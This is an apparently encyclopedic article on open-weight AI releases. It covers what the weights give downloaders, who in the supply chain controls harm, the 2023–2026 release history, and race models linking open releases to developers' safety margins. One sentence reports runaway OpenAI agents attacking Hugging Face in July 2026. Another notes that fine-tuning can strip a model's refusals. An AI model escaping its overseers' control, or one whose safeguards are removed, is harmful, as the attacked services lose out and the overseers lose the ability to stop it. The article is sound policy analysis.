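# Open-weight AI releases: their effect on rival developers and on liability for downstream harm

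## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight release publishes a trained AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Researchers have shared weights since at least 2012, mostly without controversy. Releases became more controversial as the shared models approached the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. The debate intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, one of the strongest models then available, and officials in Washington discussed restricting Chinese open models.

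A large language model such as GPT or Claude consists of a fairly short program and an enormous set of numbers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers, like dials, until the model predicts text well. The numbers hold much of what the model has learned. Training is expensive, but it produces a file that is easy to copy.

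Public debate often treats "open weights" and "open source" as interchangeable. An open-source model comes with enough code and information about how it was made for outsiders to study it properly, though researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much a developer must disclose. A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data or history. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, ranks the research models OLMo and Pythia as more open than Meta's Llama 3 because their makers published more components and imposed fewer restrictions. Even official sources can use the terms loosely. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) calls Kimi K3 "open-source", while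 its developer, Moonshot, keeps to "open weight", as Willison (2026) observes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

A rival who downloads weights gets a finished product but learns less about how to build the next one than it would from the training data and code. A company that builds on weights of unclear origin cannot fully check what went into them, which could make it hard to show that it took care if it later has to.

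### What the downloader gains and the developer gives up

A person with the weights can run the model privately, study its internal workings, sell access to it or build it into a product. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. An insurer might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its own claims letters so that it writes in the company's style. Someone else can use the same procedure to remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. Partnership on AI notes that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the aims and skill of the person doing it.

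Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes it as training a model on a second model's answers to millions of questions, and gives Meta's small Muse Glimmer, distilled from the larger Muse Spark, as a harmless example. Distillation does not require the weights, because anyone with an account can collect answers from a closed model. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of doing this to American companies. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Moonshot denied it and several researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible. Once a model's weights are released, its developer can no longer see the questions or close the account of whoever sends them.

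Few individuals have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI computation needs. Most people who use K3 will rent it from a company that has this hardware, so hosting companies keep a good deal of practical control over the largest open models. They have less control over smaller models, which more people can run themselves. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta's October 2026 release runs on two Apple desktop computers.

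Dario Amodei, who heads the closed-model company Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer revoke access, add safeguards or prevent misuse. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the technical reasons are clear. The developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers, because they send no logs back, and it has no accounts to suspend. It can publish a corrected version, but the law professor Chinmayi Sharma told GZERO Media that users can keep running the old one after the developer has found a serious vulnerability in it. For the same reason, developers can't recall released weights, and Partnership on AI concedes that they will in effect be unable to decommission systems that others have built on them.

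Users sometimes want open-weight models because closed models refuse their requests. In July 2026, runaway OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face first turned to closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. According to RedMonk, it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A developer still controls what it does before it uploads the weights. Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3's successor (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Meta said its October model had extra safety training and met the thresholds of its internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither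 shows how much of this work would survive determined fine-tuning. In 2024, Partnership on AI judged research on hard-to-remove safeguards to be at a fairly early stage. A developer can also sell access for a while before posting the weights and watch how people use the model. RedMonk puts the usual gap between access and posting at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones, and thinks commercial motives now explain such delays better than safety reviews do.

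K3's licence, which Willison quotes, requires any business that sells access to hosted models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. A clause like this can bind an identifiable company with assets, but it does very little against an anonymous downloader. Such licences also usually rest on copyright, and the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all.

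### Who stands between the developer and the harm

A released model usually passes through several parties before it affects anyone. Partnership on AI distinguishes four kinds of business in this chain, which also includes the user and the victim.

| Actor | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Base developer | Training data, testing and built-in safeguards; the licence; whether and when to publish |
| Fine-tuner | Which behaviours to add, keep or remove in the altered copy |
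| Host | Which models it lists; if it also runs them, who uses them and for what |
| Application builder | Filters, monitoring and complaint channels in the finished product |
| User | The request, and what happens to the output |
| Victim | Nothing in the chain |

Several parties can help prevent fake sexual images of a real person, but none fully controls the outcome. The base developer could have screened its training data for harmful material. The fine-tuner could have kept a content filter, or may be the person who removed it. A host can refuse to list models tailored to making such images, and an application builder can detect the images and let people report them. The victim has probably never dealt with any of these parties.

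Hosts vary most in how much control they have over a model's use. A company that runs the model on its own machines can monitor requests and enforce its terms much as a closed developer would. A website that only offers the files for download cannot see how they are used afterward, though it can take down or hide a listing.

One firm may also hold several of these roles. *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (Anews, 2026) reports that Amazon develops its own open model and hosts models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot through its Bedrock service. With closed models, a single company often holds most of the roles, which makes it easier to say who should have acted but also concentrates control. Partnership on AI warns that when the roles are split among many parties, some responsibilities can go unmet.

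### From LLaMA to Ergo

Early AI models were often released with their weights, including AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model, and OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights in 2019, citing spam and offensive output among its reasons, but released them nine months later. It kept the weights of GPT-3, the next model, closed. Closed release became more common as the commercial value of these systems became clear.

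Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models with LLaMA in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew far more attention with a strong model at Christmas 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. RedMonk dates the real contest between open and closed models from the Christmas release. The chipmaker Nvidia temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value 33 days after that release. OpenAI returned to publishing weights with the gpt-oss family, which Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) announced on 5 August 2025.

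Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Moonshot called it the first open model of its size class. By Moonshot's own account, K3 trailed two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and beat the others in its tests. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The release therefore included some know-how as well as the model. On the same day, Willison counted seven companies already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

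Others followed quickly. Alibaba released the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max under a commercially restrictive licence, and a 27-billion-parameter version on ordinary open-source terms. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the weights online on 5 November.

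American firms had mostly published smaller models until 15 October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, and ranked it first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks that it reported. If Amazon's figures are right, the claim in Meta's title held for less than seven weeks. Amazon also reported that Ergo performed well behind the newest closed models on software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses.

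### Why give it away

At Amazon's cloud conference in 2025, the head of its cloud business, Matt Garman, wondered aloud why anyone who had spent billions on a model would give it away. His company gave away a model of its own at the same conference a year later. RedMonk explains such releases as a tactic by companies that make their money from something else.

Companies that release a model's weights often make their money from a complementary product. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and a good free model gives people a reason to buy them. IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models. Amazon rents out computing power and designs chips, and it built Ergo together with a new chip system of its own (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Google and Meta can also pay for models out of their advertising profits.

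Moonshot, by contrast, has no chip or advertising business to support it. Three days after unveiling K3, it had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights makes use of computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. Moonshot still sells its own service, and its licence suggests that it also wants a share of what the larger hosts earn.

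Developers around the world also adapt and improve a published model without being on the company's payroll, which Sharma considers particularly useful to a company trying to displace an incumbent. China encourages open releases by supporting developers through vehicles such as an $8 billion state investment fund, and Xi Jinping has presented openness as the fairer way to spread AI. In the United States, worry about relying on Chinese models has become another reason to publish. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on general AI, said that customers were asking for an American alternative.

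None of these motives commits a company to publishing its next model, and it can change its policy whenever its incentives change. Meta went from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark and back to open releases within 2026, and Moonshot tightened its terms between K2 and K3. However, a company cannot take back weights it has already posted.

### Three separate disputes

Arguments about open weights often involve two separate questions. The first is whether a published model lets other developers reach the frontier sooner than they otherwise would, given that they can also distil closed models and train their own. The second is whether it changes a developer's safety margin, meaning the testing, delay and safeguards it keeps beyond what it needs to sell its model. A company whose free competitor is close behind might trim that margin, or might decide that customers will pay for it. Open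 releases could speed up every laboratory without making any of them careless, or they could cause a market leader to rush while teaching its rivals almost nothing.

Responsibility for harm would be a problem even if there were only one developer. One person downloads a model and retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests, another hosts the altered copy, and a third uses it to defraud someone. A court then has to decide whether the company that released the original weights owes the victim anything.

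## The case that open releases speed up rivals and reduce safety

The argument that open releases make AI development more dangerous depends on two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that released weights make developers behind the frontier more capable. The second is that developers take less care when their lead shrinks.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom linked faster progress by rivals to reduced safety. He imagined developers continuously publishing their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as they could. He reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then build systems close to the state of the art, which makes the last stage of the race to superintelligent AI tighter.

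A leader in a tight race loses the option of pausing, or of using safety measures that reduce its system's performance. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival go ahead. Similarly, if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far in front could accept that while it looked for a better method or negotiated an agreement with the others. Bostrom added that a larger pool of developers near the frontier is more likely to include one that will proceed without adequate safeguards.

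He thought that openness would probably also speed up AI research, at least when a single developer chose it voluntarily. Safety research would gain less than other research, since safety researchers publish most of their work anyway. He expected the change in pace to be modest and gave much more weight to how close the race was. He could not tell whether a general rule requiring openness would speed research up or slow it down, because companies may spend less on research if they cannot keep the resulting ideas to themselves.

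Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Outside researchers can find dangers that a developer's own staff are too optimistic to notice, and a small group is less likely to monopolise a technology that many others have. Rivals who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. He added that whatever developers publish long before the dangerous stage will probably have spread by then anyway, so a project could start open and close later. However, a developer that keeps the option to close can't use its openness as a credible promise to share. Meta's switch from open to closed models and back shows that such a promise may be unreliable.

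The argument is weaker for weights in one respect, because they reveal less know-how than the code and ideas Bostrom had in mind. But he expected differences in computing power to keep some developers ahead of others even after they shared their algorithms, and anyone who downloads a finished model gets the results of another company's computing power for free. They still need their own computing power to train the next model.

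### The argument in 2025 and 2026

More recent versions of this worry focus on how competition makes developers less cautious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a company that cuts its safety testing to deploy sooner. This pressures its competitors to do the same, and they all spend less on safety than they would like while their relative positions hardly change.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It assumes that highly capable AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. Officials who could not accept falling behind a rival might then tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) discuss the September 2026 calls by Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies to slow frontier development. One obstacle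 they identify is that each firm may expect a rival to continue at full speed if it slows down itself.

These arguments are about competition in general. They count against open weights only if releases make the competition closer at the point where closeness affects the leader's behaviour. A formal model helps show where that point is.

### Why a smaller lead means less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of being first.

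The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. By going just below that level it wins, and its expected payoff is then very nearly s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, the AI is safe with probability s, and the runner-up values that outcome at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e). Cutting safety in order to win is worthwhile for the runner-up when

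s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would overtake it by choosing a lower one. The leader has no reason to go below D/e, because it already wins at that level and would only increase its own risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which describes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

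The risk of disaster is 1 minus the leader's safety. The table shows what happens when its lead falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Enmity | Risk with a lead of 0.6 | Risk with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows how to measure a real company's lead on this scale, so the percentages only illustrate how the model works. Lower enmity never makes a given lead more dangerous, but the same loss of lead raises the risk by 60 percentage points at an enmity of 0.5 and by only 40 at an enmity of 1. Once the lead is smaller than the enmity e, each further loss of 0.1 reduces safety by 0.1/e, which is more when e is small. A leader that looks completely safe may be close to the point where its safety begins to fall quickly.

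A release could also reduce enmity, since Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust between teams. Safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity (D/e), so a release makes the leader less careful only if it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than it shrinks enmity. To offset a fall in the lead from 0.6 to 0.2, enmity would have to fall from 1 to a third. That seems a lot to expect from publishing one model, particularly when the company may not release the next one.

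The number of teams also affects the risk. In the paper's model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum. If that maximum and enmity are both 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. A release that made new teams serious contenders could therefore raise the risk by narrowing the gap between the leading teams.

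Knowing rivals' capabilities also increases the danger. With the same settings and two teams, the risk is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Published weights let competitors examine a model as closely as they like, but this probably has little extra effect because competitors can already test closed models by buying access.

### Whose release matters

When capabilities are public in the model, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up affects safety. A release that improves the capabilities of ten teams far behind does not change the leader's choice if none of them reaches second place.

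If a leader has a capability of 1.0, a runner-up 0.4 and a laggard 0.1, with enmity at 1, the leader's lead over the runner-up is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If the leader then publishes its model and this lifts the runner-up to 0.8 and the laggard to 0.7, the lead falls to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%. The laggard gains the most, but its gain doesn't affect the risk.

If the runner-up publishes instead, the laggard might rise to about 0.4, and the leader still has a lead of 0.6. That lead would shrink if the laggard combined the released model with its own strengths and overtook the runner-up, or if outside developers improved the runner-up's model by more than the leader could learn from it. If the laggard publishes, the other two are unlikely to learn much from a model weaker than their own, so the risk stays at about 40%.

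In Moonshot's own tests, K3 ranked behind two closed American models, so its release looks more like a move by a laggard than by the leader. But capability in the theoretical model means the ability to build the next AI, and a company's best published model is an imperfect measure of that ability.

This comparison takes the decision to publish as given. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) examine when a team would want to publish. They believe theirs is the first model of the AI race in which teams explicitly choose between open and closed development. Each team starts from a position that reflects its own progress. A team that publishes gains from the wider community, through benefits such as bug fixes, model improvements and easier recruitment, but each competitor also gains from what the team has published. They assume that these gains are independent of one another,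 and they allow for partial openness, giving open weights as an example.

The race is winner-takes-all, so a team cares about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. It publishes if doing so improves its own position more than its best rival's. Other teams may also benefit from the release, and one of them may become the new best rival.

Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that when everyone else is closed, lower-ranked teams have more reason to open up. In a hypothetical case, if a team scoring 3 publishes and gains 1 while a leader scoring 10 gains 0.2, the gap between them shrinks from 7 to 6.2. But if the leader publishes, gaining 1 itself and raising a runner-up from 8 to 10.5, its lead falls from 2 to 0.5, so it would do better to stay closed.

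The paper also finds that if teams can publish partially, at least one stable set of choices about openness always exists. If teams can only be fully open or fully closed, determining whether any stable outcome exists besides everyone staying closed is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large race. Standard optimisation software can handle small races.

The 2026 model has no safety variable, but it can be combined with the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* if both papers' measures of position mean the same thing. The leader's payoff in the model is its lead, D, and the runner-up's is minus D as long as the leader remains its best rival. A leader acting on this payoff publishes only when it expects to keep its lead. A runner-up publishes when it expects to close the gap, and closing the gap makes the leader less safe.

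In this model, the leader has good reason to avoid the release that could do the most harm, but the runner-up has a reason to publish in exactly the cases where publishing reduces safety. A laggard has no reason to mind if its release helps the runner-up more than the leader, as long as the runner-up doesn't take first place. The model leaves out the motives of companies that publish to sell chips or cloud services, and these companies might publish in other cases too.

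Mladenovic and colleagues also ask when private choices serve society's interest, which they measure by the total scientific progress of all teams. This measure can't settle whether a release is desirable, because when all the gains are positive, every release adds to total progress, even one that leaves the leader no time for testing. Their condition for private choices to maximize total progress also allows some teams to remain closed, which is hard to reconcile with their formula when all the gains are positive.

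### What if there is no single prize?

The race modeled in *Racing to the Precipice* ends when one team wins, but real AI companies sell products year after year, and second place can be profitable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy. Enmity is then low, and the leader can take more safety precautions. Free alternatives could also reduce the profits that firms are racing for.

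In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models laboratories competing for a commercial prize that only one can win, though all of them keep a valuable business. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, but safety research stays at 5%, so they can be more cautious only by going more slowly.

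In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, they devote 0.33% to it and the chance falls to 12%. The reward for arriving first accounts for most of the racing in this example, so a narrow lead would do less damage in a market that rewarded speed less. But Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and set the importance of arriving first so that the laboratories would race at the chosen speed. The figures therefore can't show how strong the effect is in the real industry.

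More competitors still raise the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four or five. A release that turned another company into a frontier laboratory would raise the risk in Gan's main example, as it would in the older model.

Complete openness has the opposite effect. Gan considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately and so share a single frontier. None can get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger they all face, so they slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. The chance of catastrophe in Gan's model falls to 6%. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a team with no lead takes no safety precautions. The results differ because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team can pull ahead by cutting corners on safety, whereas Gan's fully open laboratories get no private advantage from hurrying.

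An ordinary weight release leaves most of that private advantage intact. Gan points out that delaying publication gives the publisher a head start for the length of the delay, that laboratories can keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what domestic laboratories publish. American developers often sell access to a model for months before posting its weights, which gives them such a head start. A market with occasional releases of finished models looks much more like the race in which developers gain by cutting corners.

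In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms earn profits continuously instead of competing for a prize. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's capability grows. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can make safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can race, pause or advance at the same speed as safety knowledge.

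If the risk is low, always racing is the only one of the two patterns that can last. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a safe pace even when they are tied. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows to a safe pace and lets its rival catch up, after which both continue safely. With the same lead, profits and danger, it races if it expects the rival to keep racing after catching up, because slowing down would then be worth 0.3396 to it, against 0.3448 for racing.

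A small lead doesn't always make a leader less careful. A follower that catches up quickly can shorten a cautious leader's wait, and an open release might help it catch up. This only works if the leader believes that the follower will then slow down too, which is harder to believe when progress is secret. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can watch one another and respond over time, and find that they have more trouble sustaining a safe pace when rivals' internal models stay hidden for longer. In the older model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose only once, ignorance of other teams' capabilities reduces the risk.

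### Does safety always cost speed?

Under the score c − s, every precaution is a competitive loss. That is plausible for delaying a launch or running long tests whose results customers never see, but less plausible for work that stops a model from inventing facts or deleting a customer's files, because customers want those improvements anyway.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition can lead companies to spend too much or too little on safety research, depending on how its returns compare with those of other research. Safety is hard to separate from product quality, and fierce competition should encourage considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident. But the paper argues that frontier companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to deal with rare catastrophes. The race model fits this research much better than it fits work on everyday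 reliability.

The risk of disaster also depends on how much safety lowers a team's score. Suppose that each unit of safety lowers the score by only a quarter of a unit. The runner-up must then give up four times as much safety to overcome the same lead, so the leader can hold a safety level of 4D/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 20% instead of 80%. If safety improved a product enough to help a team win, every team would choose maximum safety, regardless of the size of the lead.

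Cheaper or more effective precautions may also lead companies to go faster. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The chance would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. A company under competitive pressure can thus do more testing and still give up the delay that makes up the rest of its safety margin.

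Developers that are behind may cut safety before leaders do. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous choices. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a similar result, with less capable teams choosing less safety when each team knows only its own capability.

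How people play a game is only limited evidence of how laboratories behave, but the result complicates the case against open releases. A release that helps a struggling follower catch up might make that follower less desperate and therefore more careful, while making the leader more nervous. In the race model, only the winner's safety affects the outcome, so the follower's extra care helps only if it has a real chance of winning. In practice, a company in third place can also cause an accident, so its precautions matter whoever is ahead.

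## The case that open releases do not worsen the race

A close race is dangerous because each company wants the reward for being ahead. A free model can shrink that reward, since customers won't pay much for something only slightly better than what they can download. Some people therefore argue that open releases slow the race or leave it unchanged. Other defenders of open weights care less about the pace of AI than about who will control it.

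### What customers will pay for a better model

In 2024 the researcher Jessica Taylor put the economic argument into a simple model. She assumed that one company sells a closed model to identical customers, who can all use the best free model instead, and she ignored the cost of running either. A customer then pays only for the value that the closed model adds over the free one. If the closed model is worth 10 a day, the company can charge 10 when there is no free alternative, but only 2 when the best free model is worth 8.

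Let f(x) be the daily value to a customer of a model that cost x to train. If the best free model cost x and the closed model cost y, then n customers bring in the following revenue over m days:

nm[f(y) − f(x)]

A better free model raises f(x) and cuts this revenue. But when the company decides whether to train a stronger model at cost z, it compares its revenue with and without the upgrade. The difference is nm[f(z) − f(y)], which does not depend on f(x). The table shows the daily price per customer when an upgrade would raise the closed model's value from 10 to 12.

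| Value of the best free model | Price without the upgrade | Price with the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A free model that is worse than the company's current model lowers the total profit from staying in the race, but not the extra profit from upgrading. Once the free model overtakes the current one, it lowers that extra profit too. If the upgrade costs the equivalent of 1.5 per customer per day, the company will upgrade when the free model is worth 8, but not when it expects a free model worth 11 to appear soon.

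An upgrade would add 2 to the company's price whether or not the free model improves from 8 to 10. If the free model stays at 8, the upgrade raises the price from 2 to 4. If it improves to 10, the price falls from 2 to nothing, and the upgrade brings it back to 2. From inside the company, the release can therefore seem to have created a reason to upgrade, because the upgrade now restores a lost price.

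Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, drew a similar conclusion in July 2026 but saw it as bad news. cloudmagazin (2026) quotes him calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI infrastructure. In his view, they give people capable AI about as quickly as closed models do, but they slow progress at the frontier, because developers earn too little to pay for the next training run when a free competitor soon matches their lead. OpenAI sells closed models and has an interest in stressing this drawback. But for anyone who thinks the frontier is moving too fast, this slowdown is an argument for open releases.

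### When lower revenue makes a company hurry

Taylor's result assumes that a company values each extra dollar equally. Critics replied with the example of a company that would rather not advance the frontier as fast as it can but has to stay in business. Suppose it needs to earn 3 per customer per day to pay its bills. With no free rival, its current model earns 10, so it can wait. Against a free model worth 8, it earns only 2 and has to upgrade sooner than it would like, which raises its earnings to 4. If the free model is worth 11, the company earns only 1 even with the upgrade, and it fails.

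Taylor answered that a dislike of advancing the frontier would not change her result if it grew in proportion to the company's lead over the free model, because it would work like a lower price for every unit of improvement. The critics' example needs something less smooth, such as a minimum income, and one of them accepted this. Real companies do have payrolls to meet and investors to satisfy, so the objection seems serious. It also matters for safety, because a company with money to spare can choose to wait.

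The model also explains little about when a company launches. Willison (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Ball says that developers earn most of their money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

Suppose a company's new model is worth 10 a day to each customer, the best free model is worth 8, and a free model worth 10 will arrive in 100 days. The company can charge each customer the difference of 2 a day, or 200 in total, so delaying release by ten days for extra testing would cost it 20, a tenth of that total. With no free rival, it could charge 10 a day and earn 3,650 per customer in a year, and the same delay would cost it 100, or less than 3%. The free rival therefore reduces the amount of money the company loses by delaying, but increases the loss as a share of what it can earn. A company that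 only maximises profit would be more willing to test for longer when it has a free rival, but one struggling to recover its training costs might be less willing.

### Followers, founders and governments

Taylor's economic model has only one closed company. If a second closed company sells an AI model worth 9, the leader can charge only 1 for a model worth 10, assuming customers see no other difference between them. A free model worth 8 then changes nothing for the leader. This agrees with the race model with a leader and a runner-up, in which a release matters only if it narrows the gap between the two.

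A release can also make training cheaper for companies that are behind, particularly if the developer publishes details of how it built the model. Taylor leaves this out of her basic model, although she lists it among the factors that a fuller analysis should include. The free model that makes a company's training cheaper also lowers the price the company can charge, but a government that wants its own AI for security reasons may not care about that price.

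Suppose a model would be worth 12 to either a company or a government but would cost 15 to build, so neither builds it. A free model worth 8 then cuts the cost to 11. The company still stays out, because it could charge only 4 for the improvement over the free model. The government builds the model, because it is still worth 12 to it. When Taylor asked why governments should differ from companies, a critic replied that a government might expect the first country to open a large enough gap to win every later economic or military contest. Taylor's argument is therefore weaker for a race between states than for one between companies.

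Two other objections concern motives. Founders of AI companies tend to believe strongly in their own success, so poor profit prospects may take years to slow them down, and until then a free rival model may make them work faster. Developers of open models also compete for prestige. A developer that prefers slow progress but wants to have the best open model may bring forward its next release when someone else takes first place. Neither objection came with evidence of how common such motives are, but both are plausible for companies that give their models away, since those companies aren't maximising sales revenue.

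### What economic models of openness find

Economists have written in more detail about why companies open their models than about how doing so affects the race. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues consider a developer that sells access to its model and chooses both its fee and how open to be. A second company adapts the model for users. In the next period, a new developer arrives with a rival model, and the second company can switch to it.

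Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, so the second company uses it more. Some of the published material also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. Meanwhile, the second company learns how to work with the first model, and in the basic version that experience is useless with any other. It stays if

kQ ≥ η,

where Q is how much it adapted and used the first model, k is how much it learned from each unit of use, and η is the first developer's openness. Experience has to be worth at least as much as the help that openness gives to the rival.

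The developer's best choice depends on k. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the maximum openness is 1.5 and the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5. The table gives the results of Xu and colleagues' formulas for three values of k.

| Learning (k) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Does the customer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.50 | No |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
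| 0.26 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.41 | Yes |

When customers learn little from using a developer's model, the developer can't keep them anyway, so it opens fully and charges as much as it can. When they learn more, publishing less to keep them becomes worthwhile. When they learn more still, the developer cuts its fee to increase use, and customers then have so much experience with its model that it can be open again without losing them.

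A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire. At k = 0.26, the developer could no longer keep its customer, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period adaptation would fall from 5.4 to 3.1, and total welfare would also fall. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". In this example, the trap appears only near the top of the range of k they consider, and it can disappear if customers can take their experience to another model.

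The paper holds the models' capability fixed and leaves out research spending. It can explain why a company might publish more or less as its customers become less likely to leave, but it can't show whether a release would lead anyone to train a stronger model sooner. It also treats openness as a matter of degree and counts documentation and tools as part of it, so its results don't apply directly to a decision to post weights.

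Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Their data cover 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, from July 2023 to October 2025. In their account, companies publish anyway because outside developers produce data and experience that improve the next model. They infer this from the companies' choices, assuming that the companies maximise long-run value, rather than from records of what openness earned.

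Jamison and Yu's estimates partly undercut the case that releases do not worsen the race. In their data, having 100 more outside developers is associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's score. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the median in their main sample is only 0.17. A company behind the frontier could use that help to catch up. However, the estimate is based on just 62 pairs of successive models from a handful of companies and is only weakly significant.

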